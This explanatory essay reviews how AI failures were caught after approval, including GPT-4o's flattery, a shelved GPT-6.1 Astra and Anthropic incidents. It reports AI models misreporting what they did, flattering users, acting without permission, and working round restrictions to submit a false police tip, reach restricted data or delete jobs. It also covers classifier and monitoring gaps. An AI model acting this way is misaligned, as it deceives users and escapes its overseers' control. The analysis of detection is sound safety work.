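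OpenAI's automated tests of the update had generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk with each model before release said that it "felt" slightly off, but they worried about its tone and style and didn't name flattery as the problem. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company weighed the good test results against a few testers' unease and decided to release the update.

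The A/B test could hardly have caught this fault, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on what the test measured. The update added a reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The A/B test then measured users' approval again. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident, because a model that has learned to please people will score well however many users try it. The bank would make the same mistake if it judged its memo tool by how much the loan officers liked the drafts.

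OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night, staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI needed three days to recognise the fault and about five to remove it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Nobody can easily count how many of them acted on bad advice, because users who are happy with an answer don't report it.

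OpenAI added tests for flattery and planned an early trial for users who want to give feedback. It also promised to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgement. Until then, it had used its deception tests mostly to track progress.

### A model that OpenAI never released

Seventeen months later, deception did stop a release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the plan (Zeff, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the same day that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (2026).

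The model did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Each fault makes the other worse, since a user who relies on the model's account may never learn that it exceeded its task. The model OpenAI gave up was better than its earlier ones at finishing difficult work without help.

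No customer had used the model, so the failure did no known harm outside the company. OpenAI decided to concentrate on the safety of later models instead of releasing this one. Its tests were well suited to the problem because the testers were looking for deception and could compare the results with those of the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. With Astra, OpenAI had also introduced alignment tests that can block a model even from use inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes these tests as one of several layers, after isolation during research and before the safeguards for public use.

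OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 doesn't prove that the model would have done damage. The company set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it was careful or overcautious. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, supports the decision but objects that a private company made it alone. The history of GPT-4o supports this objection. In 2025 OpenAI released that model despite a warning from its testers, and no outside body had to approve the release.

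### Three faults in the servers

Tests before release examine the model, but a sound model can give bad answers if the machines that run it are faulty. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how this happened in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong routing | 5 August | Some ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long ones | 4 September |
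| Corrupted output | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| Faulty choice of words | 25 or 26 August | The system sometimes discarded the most probable next fragment of text | 4 September for one model, 12 September for others |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of requests. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong servers. The system also tended to keep sending a user to the same server, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong and contradicted them.

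Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only in late August. Its tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which made it hard to find examples to study.

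An overall test score was unlikely to reveal the fault. Suppose a model answers 70 per cent of test questions correctly on the right servers and 50 per cent on the wrong ones. If 0.8 per cent of requests go to the wrong servers, its average falls to 69.84 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this drop at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, engineers would need about 1.3 million questions from before the fault and as many from after it. If 16 per cent of requests went to the wrong servers, they would need about 3,300 each time. But if they tested each group of servers separately, they would need only about 90 questions per group to detect the 20-point difference.

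The faulty choice of words surfaced in August 2025, when Anthropic's engineers removed a workaround they had added in December 2024 for a related bug. They thought they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had been hiding a deeper fault. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change how the fault behaved. The engineers never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too as a precaution.

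Anthropic then developed more sensitive tests and planned to run tests continuously on the live servers. It marked the incident as resolved on 17 September in its public log, *Model output quality* (2025). The company still depended on complaints after the repairs. In April 2026 it published another postmortem after a new series of complaints about Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reports that several heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and that one user didn't trust the company to have found every problem.

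### A safeguard that was off for eleven months

Nobody complained about the next failure, a gap in Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic pays contractors to talk with its models and rate their answers. In May 2025 it released its first models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but these classifiers didn't run on the contractors' conversations until April 2026. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access without these classifiers and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic admits that many of these vendors could not have screened out an attacker.

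The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Reviewers therefore saw no alarms from this traffic, whether or not contractors behaved properly. The February 2026 risk report also missed the gap because it did not cover these platforms.

Neither The Next Web nor the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* explains how Anthropic discovered the setting. In April 2026, the month the gap closed, an outside tip revealed that a few contractors had used a flaw in a data collection platform to reach models outside their assigned work. Anthropic may have found the setting while investigating that incident, but this is a guess. The public learned of the gap on 14 August, about four months after it closed.

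Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message sent on the platforms during the eleven months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from contractors whose job was to attack the model. Staff read all 62 remaining conversations and a random sample of 30 from the deliberate attacks. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful covered material with both harmful and legitimate uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

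This is reassuring about the 62 conversations, but less so about the deliberate attacks. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have been hired by one of its vendors to do that work, and such a person's requests would look like part of the job. If staff drew their 30 from the 378 and found nothing, as many as 34 of the 378 could still have been malicious, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Reading the other 348 at fifteen minutes each would take one person a couple of weeks, which seems like little work after a gap of this size. It would still miss any harmful conversation that Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

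### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's form and indicated that it might know something about one of the cases. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records. It had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator.

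Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) appeared two days later. It describes incidents in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data behind an access restriction, or got around the limits of its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. It briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

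Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works round a restriction instead of stopping. The police tip also had a simpler cause, since the task let the model act on real pages that nobody had selected for safety. A technical sandbox with a copy of the site would have kept the tip off the real one. The only check known to have stopped the tip was the police site's own.

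In August, after earlier incidents, Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks a model when it tries to escape from a test or unexpectedly obtains internet access. It might not have caught the tip, because this model was meant to use real websites. Anthropic has since begun changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, and has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension is the more dependable fix, but it makes the tests less realistic.

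### Why some failures lasted longer

| Failure | Stage that caught it | Delay | Why earlier stages missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra deceived users and exceeded its tasks | Testing before release | None for customers | Caught before release |
| GPT-4o flattered users | Monitoring after release | 3 days | No test for flattery; the A/B test measured approval; OpenAI discounted its testers' unease |
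| Server faults degraded Claude's answers | Users' complaints, then an investigation | About three weeks for the first fault, up to 18 days for the others | Tests too insensitive, with no continuous testing on live servers |
| Classifiers didn't cover contractors | Unclear; the gap closed in April 2026 | About 11 months | The setting also turned off the record of alarms; the risk report left the platforms out |
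| Claude sent the police a false tip | Anthropic's investigation of its models' actions | 81 days until the police knew | The test used real websites; the tip, marked as spam, never reached the police |

The delay in catching each failure depended largely on whether the people affected could notice it and had a reason to report it. ChatGPT users could see the flattery, and programmers could see that their code had got worse, although Anthropic took weeks to recognise the pattern. A contractor had no reason to complain that the model refused too few requests. The police never saw the false tip, so they could not report it.

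The August risk report describes another unmonitored failure. An employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. The agent started others with permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. According to the blog post on the report, Anthropic found the agents only because of the damage. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a record.

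An organisation can look for silent failures by testing its safeguards. Each day, software could try every route into the model with a request that the classifiers should block, and alert somebody if the model answered. This would probably have exposed the contractor gap within a day. The bank could similarly submit a test draft based on outdated accounts each morning and confirm that its date check holds the draft back. These tests cover only the routes the organisation has listed, so they work best with a complete inventory of who can reach the model and how. Anthropic had left its contractor platforms out of its risk assessment, and might have left them out of a daily test for the same reason.

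A long delay doesn't necessarily mean more harm. GPT-4o's flattery lasted a few days, but it reached far more people than the contractor gap did in eleven months.

### Recalls of medical devices

Five cases can't show how often failures get past approval, because that would take a complete list of approved systems and a record of which ones later failed. The closest equivalent is in medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists the AI-enabled devices it has authorised and keeps records of recalls. Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the list with the recall records in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a study in JAMA Health Forum.

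Of the 950 devices authorised by November 2024, 60 (6.3 per cent) had been recalled at least once, with 182 recalls in total. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls, and delays or loss of function caused 44. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalled devices lacked clinical validation, meaning evidence from tests with patients. Many medical devices reach the US market because they are similar enough to an existing one, and this route often requires no such tests.

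The timing supports close monitoring in the first year, though less strongly than it seems. A device authorised in early 2024 could only have had an early recall by the end of the study, so recent devices raise the share of early recalls. For the same reason, the 6.3 per cent underestimates how many of these devices will eventually be recalled. It also doesn't directly measure how serious the faults were, since a recall can mean a software update instead of removal from hospitals. The fault may also have nothing to do with the AI.

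Most of these devices are narrow programs rather than large models. They typically look for one kind of problem in a medical image, and they can't write a memo or send an e-mail. A general model has many more ways to fail, so the bank can't use 6.3 per cent to estimate how often a language model will fail after approval. No public agency keeps an equivalent list of approved language models and their recalls.

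Publicly traded companies made just over half of the devices in the study but accounted for more than 90 per cent of the recalls. They may have rushed products to market to satisfy investors. But they may also sell more units, which gives each fault more chances to appear, and have larger teams to find and report faults. The recall figures alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

### What the sample leaves out

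The table's five cases are all failures that somebody discovered, so the true delays could be much longer than it suggests. A failure that began in 2025 and is still undetected can't appear in any table, though its delay is already longer than the contractor gap's may have been. Anthropic's search for security incidents shows how easily a company can miss failures even when it is looking for them.

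After searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported in July 2026 three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

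The search found all four known incidents, which is a good sign but a small test. A search that detects only 47 per cent of incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search, so a different kind of incident might be harder to find. thezvi doubts that the company would notice a serious problem on its own, since it found the first three incidents only after events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

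As with risk reports, companies that disclose more look worse. Three of the five cases come from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, but this isn't evidence that their models fail more often than those of Google, Meta or xAI. A bank that chose its vendor by counting published failures would be rewarding vendors for publishing fewer of them.

Testing before release probably catches more than one failure in five, since companies usually don't announce faults that they find and repair early. GPT-6.1 Astra became news because OpenAI cancelled the whole model shortly before its planned launch. To compare the stages more fairly, developers would need to record every serious fault they find, including those they repair before release, along with when it began and who noticed it.
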